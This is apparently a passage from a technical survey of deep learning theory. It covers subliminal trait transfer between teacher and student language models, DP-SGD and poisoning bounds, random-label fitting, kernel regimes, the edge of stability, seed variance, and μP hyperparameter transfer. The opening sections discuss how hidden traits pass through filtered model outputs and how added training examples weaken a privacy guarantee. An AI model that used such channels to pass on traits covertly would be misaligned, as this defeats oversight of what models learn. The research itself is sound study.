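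The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not a minimum size. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses a kernel analysis to identify inputs for which transfer disappears, such as structured inputs whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to those of the task the teacher learned. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the experiments, in which the student takes many steps on filtered samples of text. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text in those samples destroys the signal.

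Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix. In its experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, disappeared when all the weights were trained, and depended on details such as the system prompt. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer without LoRA, and between models that share neither starting weights nor architecture. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites other work that found transfer between different models when the prompts covered many topics.

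None of these results contradicts the theorem. The guaranteed effect may have been too small to detect where transfer vanished, and something else must have caused the transfer between models with different starts. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes two proposed mechanisms. One involves rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different words. In the other, the student learns a vector that shifts its internal activations much as the teacher's system prompt does. A shared start is sufficient for the one-step result but apparently not necessary for transfer in practice, so giving the student different starting weights may not prevent it.

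### How these theorems achieve generality

DP-SGD applies to any architecture because it changes each training step, and Hardt et al. restrict the step sizes to control non-convex training. Kalai et al. and Cloud et al. don't need to modify training in these ways because their conclusions are much narrower.

| Guarantee | What makes the proof possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Clipping and noise at every step | Accuracy, and whatever the network learns from many examples together |
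| Stability of SGD on non-convex losses | Fast-shrinking steps, or few of them | Whether the training loss gets low |
| Hallucination bound | Calibration, and facts that follow no pattern | Which statements are false, and the effect of later training |
| Imitation theorem | A shared start and one small step | The size of the effect, and what later steps do |

Other general results have similar limitations. The bound for smooth losses guarantees that training reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but not that the loss there is low. The Tensor Programs theorem covers almost every architecture, but only in the limit of infinite width.

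Privacy is unusually easy to guarantee by changing the training procedure, because privacy losses add up over the steps. An engineer can choose the noise in advance and calculate ε for the whole run without looking at the network. Accuracy on new inputs can't be budgeted step by step in the same way, because a step that is harmless by itself may still lead towards a network that gives wrong answers.

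Generality makes the guarantee less precise, even for the influence of training data. Suppose an attacker adds five examples to the training set of a procedure with ε = 2. The probability of any given outcome can rise by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million outcome could reach 2.2%. With 50 added examples, the factor is e¹⁰⁰ and the guarantee is useless. The kernel certificates against poisoning are far more precise, but only for very wide networks.

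## Small-scale experiments that test the assumptions

Experiments on small networks show that several assumptions behind these theorems fail at ordinary settings. Image classifiers of practical width often learn differently from their infinite-width kernels. Full-batch gradient descent raises the curvature of the loss until the descent lemma no longer guarantees that each step lowers the loss. Runs that differ only in random seed can behave very differently on unusual inputs, which limits what one can prove about every run. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2022, and theorists were still working on explanations for the results in 2026.

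### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so that the labels had no relationship to the images, and retrained the same networks with the same hyperparameters.

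| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

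These runs used no data augmentation or weight decay. With true labels, all four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes, again without retuning.

The results agree with the convergence theorem of Du and colleagues, which also covers random labels, but training succeeded at a far smaller width than the theorem requires. The last network in the table has 512 hidden units, while the theorem's n⁶ factor is about 10²⁸ for 50,000 examples. The experiment isn't an exact test, because the theorem concerns full-batch gradient descent on the first layer alone. Still, the results suggest that the width requirement is so large because of the proof method, and that training needs far less.

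Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels. The networks fitted these too, and began to converge sooner than they did on real images with random labels, possibly because random images lie further apart than natural images of the same class. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, in which nearly parallel inputs make λ₀ small and the guaranteed rate slow.

The experiment is much less encouraging for theorems about generalisation. The gap between training and test accuracy for the small Inception network was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. A bound on this gap that ignores the labels, like the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues, therefore can't be below 90 points for this network. Explicit regularisation doesn't explain the difference, since random cropping and weight decay together raised the network's test accuracy on true labels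 only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

In the experiment, the networks fit random labels almost perfectly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this counts against the idea that training effectively searches only a small class of simple functions. If it did, the training error on random labels would be high.

A preference for simple functions can still be part of the explanation if the labels determine how far training has to depart from it. In the kernel limit, for example, if the output starts at zero, fitting the labels y moves the weights a squared distance of yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix. For two examples with K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the labels (1, 1) require a squared distance of 2/3, while the labels (1, −1) require 2, because the two inputs are similar under the kernel. A bound based on this distance can therefore be small for natural labels and large for random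 ones, even though the training procedure is the same. However, evaluating such a bound requires the data.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the networks learned the pattern in the correct labels while memorising the random ones. A theorem about generalisation has to allow for both.

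### Kernel predictors against trained networks

If networks of practical width behaved like their kernels, the exact results about kernel regression would apply to them. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network gives nearly the same output as kernel regression on any given test input, with high probability. The width has to exceed an unspecified polynomial in the number of examples, the depth, 1/λ₀ and other quantities. They also found an efficient way to compute the exact kernels of convolutional networks, which made it possible to compare these kernels directly with trained networks.

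*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison over more architectures. In the table below, the rows for 4, 11 and 21 layers come from Arora and colleagues. The other rows come from the 2020 paper, and each range in them covers two ways of scaling the weights. Pooling means averaging each feature over all positions in the image before the final layer.

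| Architecture | Trained network, CIFAR-10 | Exact kernel, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 46.2–47.8% | 58.1–58.3% |
| Convolutional, 4 layers, no pooling | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, no pooling | 56.7–60.7% | 66.6–66.8% |
| Convolutional, 21 layers, no pooling | 75.6% | 64.1% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, pooling | 80.3–80.6% | 77.0% |
| Convolutional, 11 layers, pooling | 82.9% | 77.4% |

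Kernel theory can explain why the fully connected networks do worse than their kernel. The theory's formula for a trained network's output includes a random term left over from the network's function before training, which the kernel predictor leaves out. In one case, subtracting each network's starting output raised accuracy from 47.8% to 53.2%. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different starting weights raised it to 58.1%, matching the kernel.

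The same averaging raises the accuracy of convolutional networks with pooling to 84–85%, further above the kernel's 77%, so random starting functions can't be the cause of the discrepancy. Common training practices also make networks differ from their kernels. With weight decay, large step sizes and early stopping, a convolutional network without pooling reached 77.5%, compared with 66.8% for its kernel.

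The kernel misses some effects of the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so shifting an image shifts the layer's response. In the infinite-width limit, this property provably has no effect on predictions if the network has no pooling. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues tested finite networks by shifting the test images. A wide convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. Shared filters helped only far from the kernel regime, in a narrow convolutional network with weight decay, which lost accuracy much more slowly.

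Single accuracy figures depend heavily on details, however. A preprocessing step that evens out the variance of the images raised the pooling kernel to 83.2%, within two points of a network trained on the same processed images. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared learning curves. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of generated images and measured how its test error fell with the number of examples n. The error is roughly proportional to n^(−β), and a larger exponent β means faster learning:

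| Predictor | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the finite network at its starting weights | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The last column follows from the exponents, since halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. If the curves keep their shape, the network's lead grows without limit as the amount of data increases. The network also kept its lead with full-batch gradient descent, without momentum, and without early stopping. A step size ten times smaller lowered the network's exponent to 0.262, closer to the kernel's.

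With 4,000 training examples, widening the network first improved accuracy and then reduced it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. In such a case, an engineer who widened a network until the kernel theorems applied would gain the guarantee but lose accuracy. The theorems apply when the width is much larger than the number of examples, and Vyas and colleagues point out that in practical networks the width is nearly always smaller.

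Vyas and colleagues also followed the kernel through training. Its predictions kept improving for most of the run, whereas earlier researchers had found that the kernel changes quickly at first and then settles. Kernels taken from fully trained networks predicted better when those networks had seen more examples, up to about a million. Vyas and colleagues claim only that realistic cases like these exist, and their experiments cover a few small image tasks. Still, these cases show that neither a fixed kernel nor one that settles after a brief initial change describes practical networks in general.

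Checking the kernel's smallest eigenvalue during training could support a convergence guarantee even if the kernel changes, but rounding error complicates the check. In the infinite-width kernels that Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues computed for networks with pooling, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic could exceed the smallest eigenvalues with about 10,000 images or more. For 50,000 images, they estimate errors of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic. An eigenvalue smaller than the error at the precision used can't support a guarantee.

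### Changing only the output scale

Comparing the accuracy of a network and a kernel does not show which difference between them matters. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach isolated one factor by changing only the size of the student's random starting weights in a student–teacher experiment, which Simon and colleagues later repeated. The student was a two-layer ReLU network, so multiplying all its starting weights by λ had the same effect as multiplying its output by λ². They started the student's units in pairs that cancelled each other, so the initial output was zero at every scale.

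As in the later repetition, the student fitted the training data at both small and large starting scales, but it found the teacher's directions only at a small scale. At a large one, its units hardly moved. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 hidden units, the test loss grew with the starting scale until it levelled off at the linearised model's loss. The architecture, data and learning rule were the same throughout, so the starting scale alone determined whether the network learned the teacher's features. A theorem that doesn't specify this scale has to cover both outcomes.

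Chizat and colleagues varied the output factor α directly in a standard convolutional network, VGG-11, which they trained on CIFAR-10. As α rose from 1 to 10⁷, accuracy dropped and then reached a plateau. They also trained widened versions of VGG-11 and of ResNet, a network with residual connections:

| Network | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, lazy training | Training accuracy, lazy training |
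|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

The low training accuracy matters because overparameterised lazy models should be able to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues prove that the training error of such models shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest singular value of the matrix of gradients. In these networks, that matrix is badly conditioned (its smallest singular values are tiny compared with its largest), so some errors shrink too slowly for any practical run to remove them. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found the same problem with a linearised pooling network, which was still below 90% training accuracy after more than ten million steps.

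Slow optimisation therefore explains some of the difference between lazy and ordinary training in the table. Exact kernel regression avoids this problem by solving for the final prediction directly. Arora and colleagues' best kernel reached 77.4% this way, without data augmentation. The student–teacher experiment is better evidence about features, because both regimes fitted the training data but only one generalised well.

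### Gradient descent at the edge of stability

For a step size η and a curvature of at most β, the descent lemma guarantees that each step lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L‖²

This guarantee vanishes as β approaches 2/η, and the loss may rise once β exceeds that value. On a quadratic loss, training diverges above this threshold, as it did in the one-point example with a step size of 0.1.

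In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. The sharpness rose during training until it crossed 2/η, where η is the step size (for a step size of 0.01, this threshold is 200). Gradient descent then became unstable, but the loss still fell over the long run as it oscillated, and the sharpness stayed near 2/η. When they reduced the step size, the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new, higher threshold.

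Taking smaller steps therefore doesn't reliably restore the lemma's assumption, because the sharpness can rise to the new limit. In these experiments, the step size η influences the curvature β that training encounters, so one can't determine β from the architecture and data before choosing η.

In *Self-Stabilization* (2022), Damian and colleagues explain the behaviour as a negative feedback loop. A Taylor expansion shows how it works. Let θ be a point on the smooth path through the middle of the oscillation, S(θ) the sharpness there, u the direction of largest curvature, and x the current displacement from the path in that direction. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

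∇L(θ) + xS(θ)u + ½x²∇S(θ)

Each of the last two terms has its own effect:

1. The term xS(θ)u multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηS at every step. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, the factor is −1.02, so the weights jump from one side of the path to the other and the oscillation grows about sevenfold in 100 steps.
2. The term ½x²∇S(θ) pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The push has the same direction on both sides of the path, because x is squared, and it strengthens as the oscillation grows.
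3. When the push outweighs the network's tendency to become sharper, the sharpness falls below 2/η. The oscillation then dies down, the push weakens, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

The one-point example diverged because its loss is quadratic. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so ∇S is zero and nothing stops the oscillation from growing.

Cohen and colleagues later used time-averaging to predict the whole path, in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). Over many steps, the displacements to either side cancel, but their squares don't. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged path with one unstable direction follows

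dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − ½σ²∇S(θ)

The size of the oscillation follows from requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η. Its rate of change, ∇S·dθ/dt, then has to be zero, which gives

σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖²

Suppose gradient flow would move two weights at the rate (3, 4), and ∇S is (0, 2). The sharpness would then rise at a rate of 8. The formula gives σ² = 4, so the correction is −½ × 4 × (0, 2) = (0, −4), and the averaged path moves at the rate (3, 0). The correction removes the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' earlier description of gradient descent as lowering the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

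Cohen and colleagues report that central flows accurately predict long training runs, and they apply the method to other optimisers too. But computing the flows takes so much computation that they can only be used on small networks and datasets. They become less accurate at large step sizes, generally work better for squared error than for cross-entropy, and may not work well for ReLU networks. The derivation above is also heuristic, because it drops the higher-order terms of the expansion and replaces a sequence of jumps with an average, without bounding the error from either step. Close agreement with experiments is good evidence for the mechanism, but a guarantee would need bounds on those errors.

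Rigorous results exist for simpler cases. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent behaves in this way. They gave a proof, covering a large region of starting points, that explains why the final sharpness lies just below 2/η. They note that on other well-understood problems, such as matrix factorisation, the final sharpness is often well below the threshold. Theorists are still extending this work. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites a 2026 convergence proof for this regime and a 2025 paper on chaos at large step sizes.

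Simon and colleagues class the edge of stability as a simple empirical law, and compare such laws to Hooke's law and others in physics. They expect deep learning theory to consist mainly of accurate predictions of average behaviour, with less emphasis on rigorous worst-case bounds. Such a law is useful for choosing step sizes, but less useful to someone who needs a guarantee about the rare run that departs from it.

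### The same procedure with different seeds

Training is random even when the architecture, data and hyperparameters are fixed, so a theorem about every run has to hold for every random draw. To measure how much the draw can matter, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the random batches of training data, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains.

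| Test | Lowest accuracy of the 100 models | Highest accuracy of the 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples similar to the training data (MNLI) | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Pairs with subject and object swapped (from HANS) | 0.0% | 66.2% |

HANS is a diagnostic dataset that tests whether a model uses a sentence's grammar or only its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the two sentences contain the same words. A model that ignores word order gets every such pair wrong, though it does almost as well as the other models on ordinary examples.

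The variation seems to reflect distinct solutions rather than small random differences around one. *Understanding the Inner Workings* reports that Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that models that generalise well and models that rely on word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggest that the loss has many local minima that attract training equally.

Not every difference between runs is meaningful, because a finite test set adds noise of its own. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates the two sources for a paraphrase-detection task. It reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, and estimates how much the error rate would vary on an unlimited supply of test examples:

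| Model | Standard deviation of error on the test set | Estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Most of the apparent difference between runs of the smaller model comes from the particular test examples, while nearly all of the difference between runs of the larger model is real. Test-set noise of less than one point also couldn't explain the 66-point range on swapped sentences.

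The experiment by McCoy and colleagues rules out a class of possible theorems. For example, no theorem can show that this procedure always produces a model that gets at least half of the swapped pairs right, because some of the 100 models got none right. A theorem that every run scores above 83% on ordinary held-out examples is consistent with all 100 runs, but it would not constrain the models' behaviour on swapped pairs. Generalisation bounds have this limitation because they concern average error on data like the training data, where swapped pairs are too rare to affect the average much.

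Theorists could instead prove that a property holds with a certain probability over the seeds, as Du and colleagues do for convergence. They could also add a condition that separates good seeds from bad ones. Such a condition would be difficult to find here, because the runs share their pretrained weights and it would have to capture the effect of a small random classifier and the order of the data. Theorems by Ma and Sojoudi and by Han and Ghoshdastidar show that such details can matter in small transformers.

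Testing more seeds is a practical substitute for a proof only when occasional failures are tolerable. If 100 independent runs all have a property, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, at the same confidence level, would take about three million runs without a failure. A theorem could cover such rare cases without training the networks, but only if the procedure does produce the property reliably. McCoy and colleagues suggest that reducing the variation between runs may require models with stronger inductive biases, which would mean changing the architecture or the training procedure before trying to prove anything about the results.

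## What large-scale training shows

Theorists have influenced the training of large models mainly through rules for adjusting settings as a model grows. The best-known rule lets engineers find a good step size on a small model and reuse it on one more than a hundred times larger. It comes from an infinite-width limit, but nobody has proved that it works for transformers, and recent experiments suggest it works partly for reasons outside the original theory.

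### How settings should change with width

Finding a good step size takes many training runs, which require too much compute at the largest scale. Searching on a small model takes less compute, but with ordinary settings the best step size depends on the network's width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the best step size shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best step size for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one.

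The maximal update parameterisation (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, specifies how the starting weights and step sizes should scale with width, so that every layer's activations change by about the same amount at any width. A linear network with n hidden units and one number x as its input shows how to choose the exponents:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ)x

In the standard setup, the uᵢ start with variance 1 and the vᵢ with variance 1/n, which keeps the starting output at a reasonable size. One gradient step with step size 1 adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ and θvᵢ to each uᵢ, where θ depends on the input and the error. The coefficient of x therefore changes by

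θΣuᵢ² + θΣvᵢ² + θ²Σuᵢvᵢ

The first sum is about n, so the output explodes as the network gets wider. Reducing the step size to 1/n prevents this, but then the uᵢ hardly move and the network is lazy. μP instead gives the two layers different step sizes, n for the uᵢ and 1/n for the vᵢ, and starts the vᵢ with variance 1/n². The first two terms then each come to about θ, and the third tends to zero. For n = 10,000 and θ = 1:

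| Scheme | Change in the coefficient of x | Typical change in each uᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, step size 1 | About 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Standard, step size 1/n | About 1 | 0.000001 |
| μP | About 2 | 1 |

Only μP changes both the output and the first layer by a moderate amount, and it does so at every large width.

The same reasoning gives the exponents for Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the step size, regardless of the gradient's size. A unit that sums n inputs can change by n times the step size if all the changes have the same sign, so the step size for hidden layers has to shrink like 1/n. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 therefore divides the step size by 16. In transformers, μP also divides attention scores by the dimension d of the vectors being compared, instead of the usual √d, because training makes those vectors correlated and their dot product then grows like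 d.

Yang, Hu and colleagues use a simpler problem to explain why the right scaling lets settings carry over. Suppose we multiply the sum of n independent random numbers of variance 1 by c, and we want the result to have variance 1. The best c is 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.01 for n = 10,000. If we write c as α/√n, the best α is 1 in both cases, so we can find it with 100 numbers and use it with 10,000.

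### Tuning a 6.7-billion-weight model

Yang, Hu and colleagues used this method to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They searched for settings on a model of width 256, which had about 40 million weights, and copied the best ones to the large model. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model once.

| Model | Validation loss | HellaSwag, no examples | LAMBADA, no examples | LAMBADA, several examples |
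|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion weights, μP | 1.98 | 72.0% | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| 6.7 billion weights, original settings, retrained | 2.03 | 66.7% | 70.8% | 77.1% |
| 13 billion weights, as published | – | 70.9% | 72.5% | 81.3% |

Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with μP, because the two models also differed in other ways. The retrained baseline mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions. The μP model kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so Yang, Hu and colleagues trained it in 32-bit arithmetic, but they didn't have the resources to retrain the baseline that way.

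A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation is better controlled. Yang, Hu and colleagues compared two methods of searching for training settings, giving both the same computing budget and repeating each search 25 times. Searching directly on a model with 40 million weights allowed five trials per search and reached a median score of 35.00 BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Searching on a model a quarter as wide allowed 64 trials, and transferring the settings it found with μP reached 35.33. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged.

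Some settings don't transfer from a small model to a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues exclude dropout and weight decay because the right amount of regularisation depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. In their transformer experiments, transfer usually required the small model to be at least 256 wide and to train for at least 5,000 steps.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several published language models as using variants of μP, including Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. It also reports that Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, that configuration files for Grok-2 suggest μP, and that the GPT-4 report cites a μP paper. The last two are only hints about how those companies train their models.

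### What theorists have proved about transfer

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gives the first proof of step-size transfer, for deep linear networks. The proof covers full-batch gradient descent with squared error on a fixed dataset, where only the middle layers train. For any fixed number of steps, the best step size under μP converges to a positive constant as the width grows, whereas under standard scaling it tends to zero.

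For a single training example x with d entries and answer y, Hayou's result for the first step is easy to interpret. In the limit, a step of size η changes the output from zero to ηLy‖x‖²/d, where L is the number of trained layers. The best step size is therefore

η = d/(L‖x‖²)

This resembles the one-point linear example, where a step size of 1/‖x‖² reached a solution immediately. The formula depends on depth but not width. At width n, the best value typically differs from this limit by order 1/√n.

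Convergence alone doesn't make transfer worthwhile. A small model is useful for tuning only if its best step size is already close to the large model's while its loss is still much worse. If its loss were close too, nobody would need the large model. Yang, Hu and colleagues called it a "theoretical puzzle" that such small models exist. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives a condition for when transfer helps. Suppose that, ignoring constants, the best loss at width n is within n^(−α) of its infinite-width value, and the best setting is within n^(−β) of its own. The loss is roughly a parabola near the best setting, so using the small model's setting at infinite width raises the loss by about n^(−2β). With a large enough budget, transfer beats tuning the large model directly exactly when 2β is greater than α.

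If α = 1, there is one setting to tune, and the computation per run grows like n², then a thousand times more total computation lets direct tuning reduce the excess loss about 16-fold. With the same increase, transfer reduces it about 32-fold if β = 1, but only 16-fold if β = 1/2.

μP does not guarantee that the condition holds. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with μP on a synthetic task whose answer depends on a few directions in the input. The best step size changed abruptly at a width of 8,192, so someone who tuned only on narrower networks would have chosen badly for wider ones.

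One conjecture about practical models is that a few directions in each weight matrix account for most of the fall in the loss and behave almost identically at every width. These directions would determine the best step size, while the remaining ones would improve the loss as the model widens. Measurements on Llama-style transformers trained with Adam are consistent with this conjecture, but with Muon the fall in the loss was spread over many more directions.

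### Extending the rule to depth

In Hayou's formula, doubling the number of layers halves the best step size, so μP's rules for width do not make settings transfer across depth. Deeper residual networks also need smaller contributions from each layer. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, study transformers in which layer ℓ computes

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L^(−α) Fₗ(hₗ)

where L is the depth and α is either 1/2 or 1. If the layers' contributions point in unrelated directions, as they do at random starting weights, their total grows like √L, and α = 1/2 keeps it stable. But training tends to push the layers in a common direction, so with α = 1/2 the step size also has to shrink like 1/√L. In very deep models, each layer then moves so little that it becomes nearly linear in its own weights. With α = 1, the hidden layers' step size doesn't depend on depth, and every layer keeps learning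 features.

Going from 2 to 128 layers, a factor of 64, changes the settings as follows:

| | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on each layer's contribution | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Multiplier on the step size of hidden layers | 1/8 | 1 |

Dey and colleagues call the second scheme CompleteP. Of the four schemes they compared over this range of depths, it was the only one whose best step size and starting variance stayed stable. They also trained models with up to 1.9 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. At the largest size, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP for models of the best shape, and 34.4% less for a model with 179 layers.

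The theory behind the scheme assumes a fixed number of training tokens, but the larger experiments increased the number of tokens with model size. In those runs, every scheme was less sensitive to the step size, so transfer mattered less. Other researchers disagree about depth. Dey and colleagues cite an earlier argument that no value of α permits true transfer, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes the literature as still divided. The 2026 limit theorems for deep transformers don't settle the question because they don't identify the best settings.

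Most of these results concern dense models, which use all their weights on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports that hyperparameters transfer successfully as such models grow, if the number of tokens and the fraction of active experts stay fixed. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (August 2026) still calls reliable transfer an open problem for large models with many small experts, for example more than 128.

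### Weight decay may do much of the work

Kosson and colleagues tested μP's assumptions over whole training runs. They measure updates in relative terms, as a fraction of the current weights or outputs. For one layer,

relative change in outputs = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio compares how strongly a layer's update and its existing weights act on the layer's inputs. When training starts from random weights, the ratio grows like the square root of the width, because the gradient points along the inputs while the weights point in random directions. μP compensates by making relative updates smaller in wider layers. But when Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA models, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, relative updates should be the same size at every width, so μP makes them too small for wide layers.

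Weight decay can correct this. In AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by the factor 1 − ηλ, and after a while this balances the growth that the updates cause. The relative size of the updates then depends only on √(ηλ). Suppose a layer becomes 16 times as wide, so that μP divides η by 16:

| | Step size | Weight decay | Relative updates late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | η/16 | λ | A quarter as large |
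| Independent weight decay | η/16 | 16λ | Unchanged |

The first row follows μP's prescription for the whole run, and the second eventually overrides it. For models with up to a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, the best step size transferred well only with independent weight decay. Earlier researchers had found the same, but Kosson and colleagues say nobody had pointed out that this conflicts with the theory.

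They attribute the falling alignment partly to batch size. When a gradient step uses B tokens in a layer of width C, the update's effect on any one token combines that token's own contribution with interference from the others. If the tokens' gradients are unrelated, the interference is about √(B/C) times as large as the token's own contribution. This ratio goes to zero as width grows with B fixed, but it was about 23 in these experiments, where B was 1,048,576 and C was about 2,048. Gradients are strongly correlated at first, which explains why μP's assumptions hold for a short time.

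On this account, μP mainly acts as a warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start of training. In a simplified model with m times the original width, it multiplies the relative updates at step t by

1/√(1 + (m² − 1)(1 − ηλ)^(2t))

With m = 16, η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, this factor starts at 1/16 and takes about 5,600 steps to reach one half. However, Kosson and colleagues found that the effect ends sooner than the model predicts. They largely reproduced the benefit of μP with an explicit exponential warm-up, while longer linear warm-ups worked less well. μP was still slightly more stable at large step sizes.

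A defender of μP can reply that practitioners already apply this correction. CompleteP multiplies weight decay by the width ratio, which is the independent version, and Kosson and colleagues themselves call that combination valid and practical. They also use only AdamW in their main experiments and suggest that optimisers like Muon may avoid the problem.

But later papers mostly support the challenge. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites several studies in which transfer works mainly early in training and lasts longer only if weight decay is adjusted. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues that the right quantity to transfer is an effective learning rate that depends on both step size and weight decay. It adds that μP does not directly cover transfer to larger datasets. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under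 Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) reports reliable transfer with an optimiser that violates μP's usual assumptions, so those assumptions aren't necessary for transfer.

Engineers therefore got a useful rule from the original theory, even though the theory doesn't fully explain why the rule works. They can test the rule before relying on it, whereas a guarantee that depended on the alignment assumptions would not hold when those assumptions were false.

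### Schedules and batch sizes

Convex optimisation theory predicts some features of large training runs surprisingly well, although the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Engineers usually reduce the step size towards the end of a run, and the loss then drops sharply. A model with a single weight w and loss |w| shows why. The slope is always 1 or −1, so each step moves the weight by the step size. Starting from w = 1 with a step size of 0.3, gradient descent reaches 0.1 and then alternates between 0.1 and −0.2 forever. If the next four steps have sizes 0.24, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06 instead, the weight moves from 0.1 to −0.14, 0.04, −0.08 and −0.02, and the loss ends at 0.02.

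For any convex loss whose gradients have length at most G, the average excess loss over T steps of constant size η is at most

D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

where D is the distance from the start to a solution. The first term favours large steps, which cover the distance sooner, and the second favours small ones, which overshoot less. The bound is smallest at η = D/(G√T), so a run four times as long should use a step size half as large.

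*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound for runs that keep the step size constant and then reduce it linearly to zero. The final reduction removes a logarithmic factor from the bound, which follows much the same curve as the losses of real language models, including the drop at the end. Using the bound to choose step sizes when extending a run or changing its schedule improved the training of Llama-type models with 124 million and 210 million weights. Those models are small by current standards. The agreement concerns the shape of the curve, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a non-convex loss.

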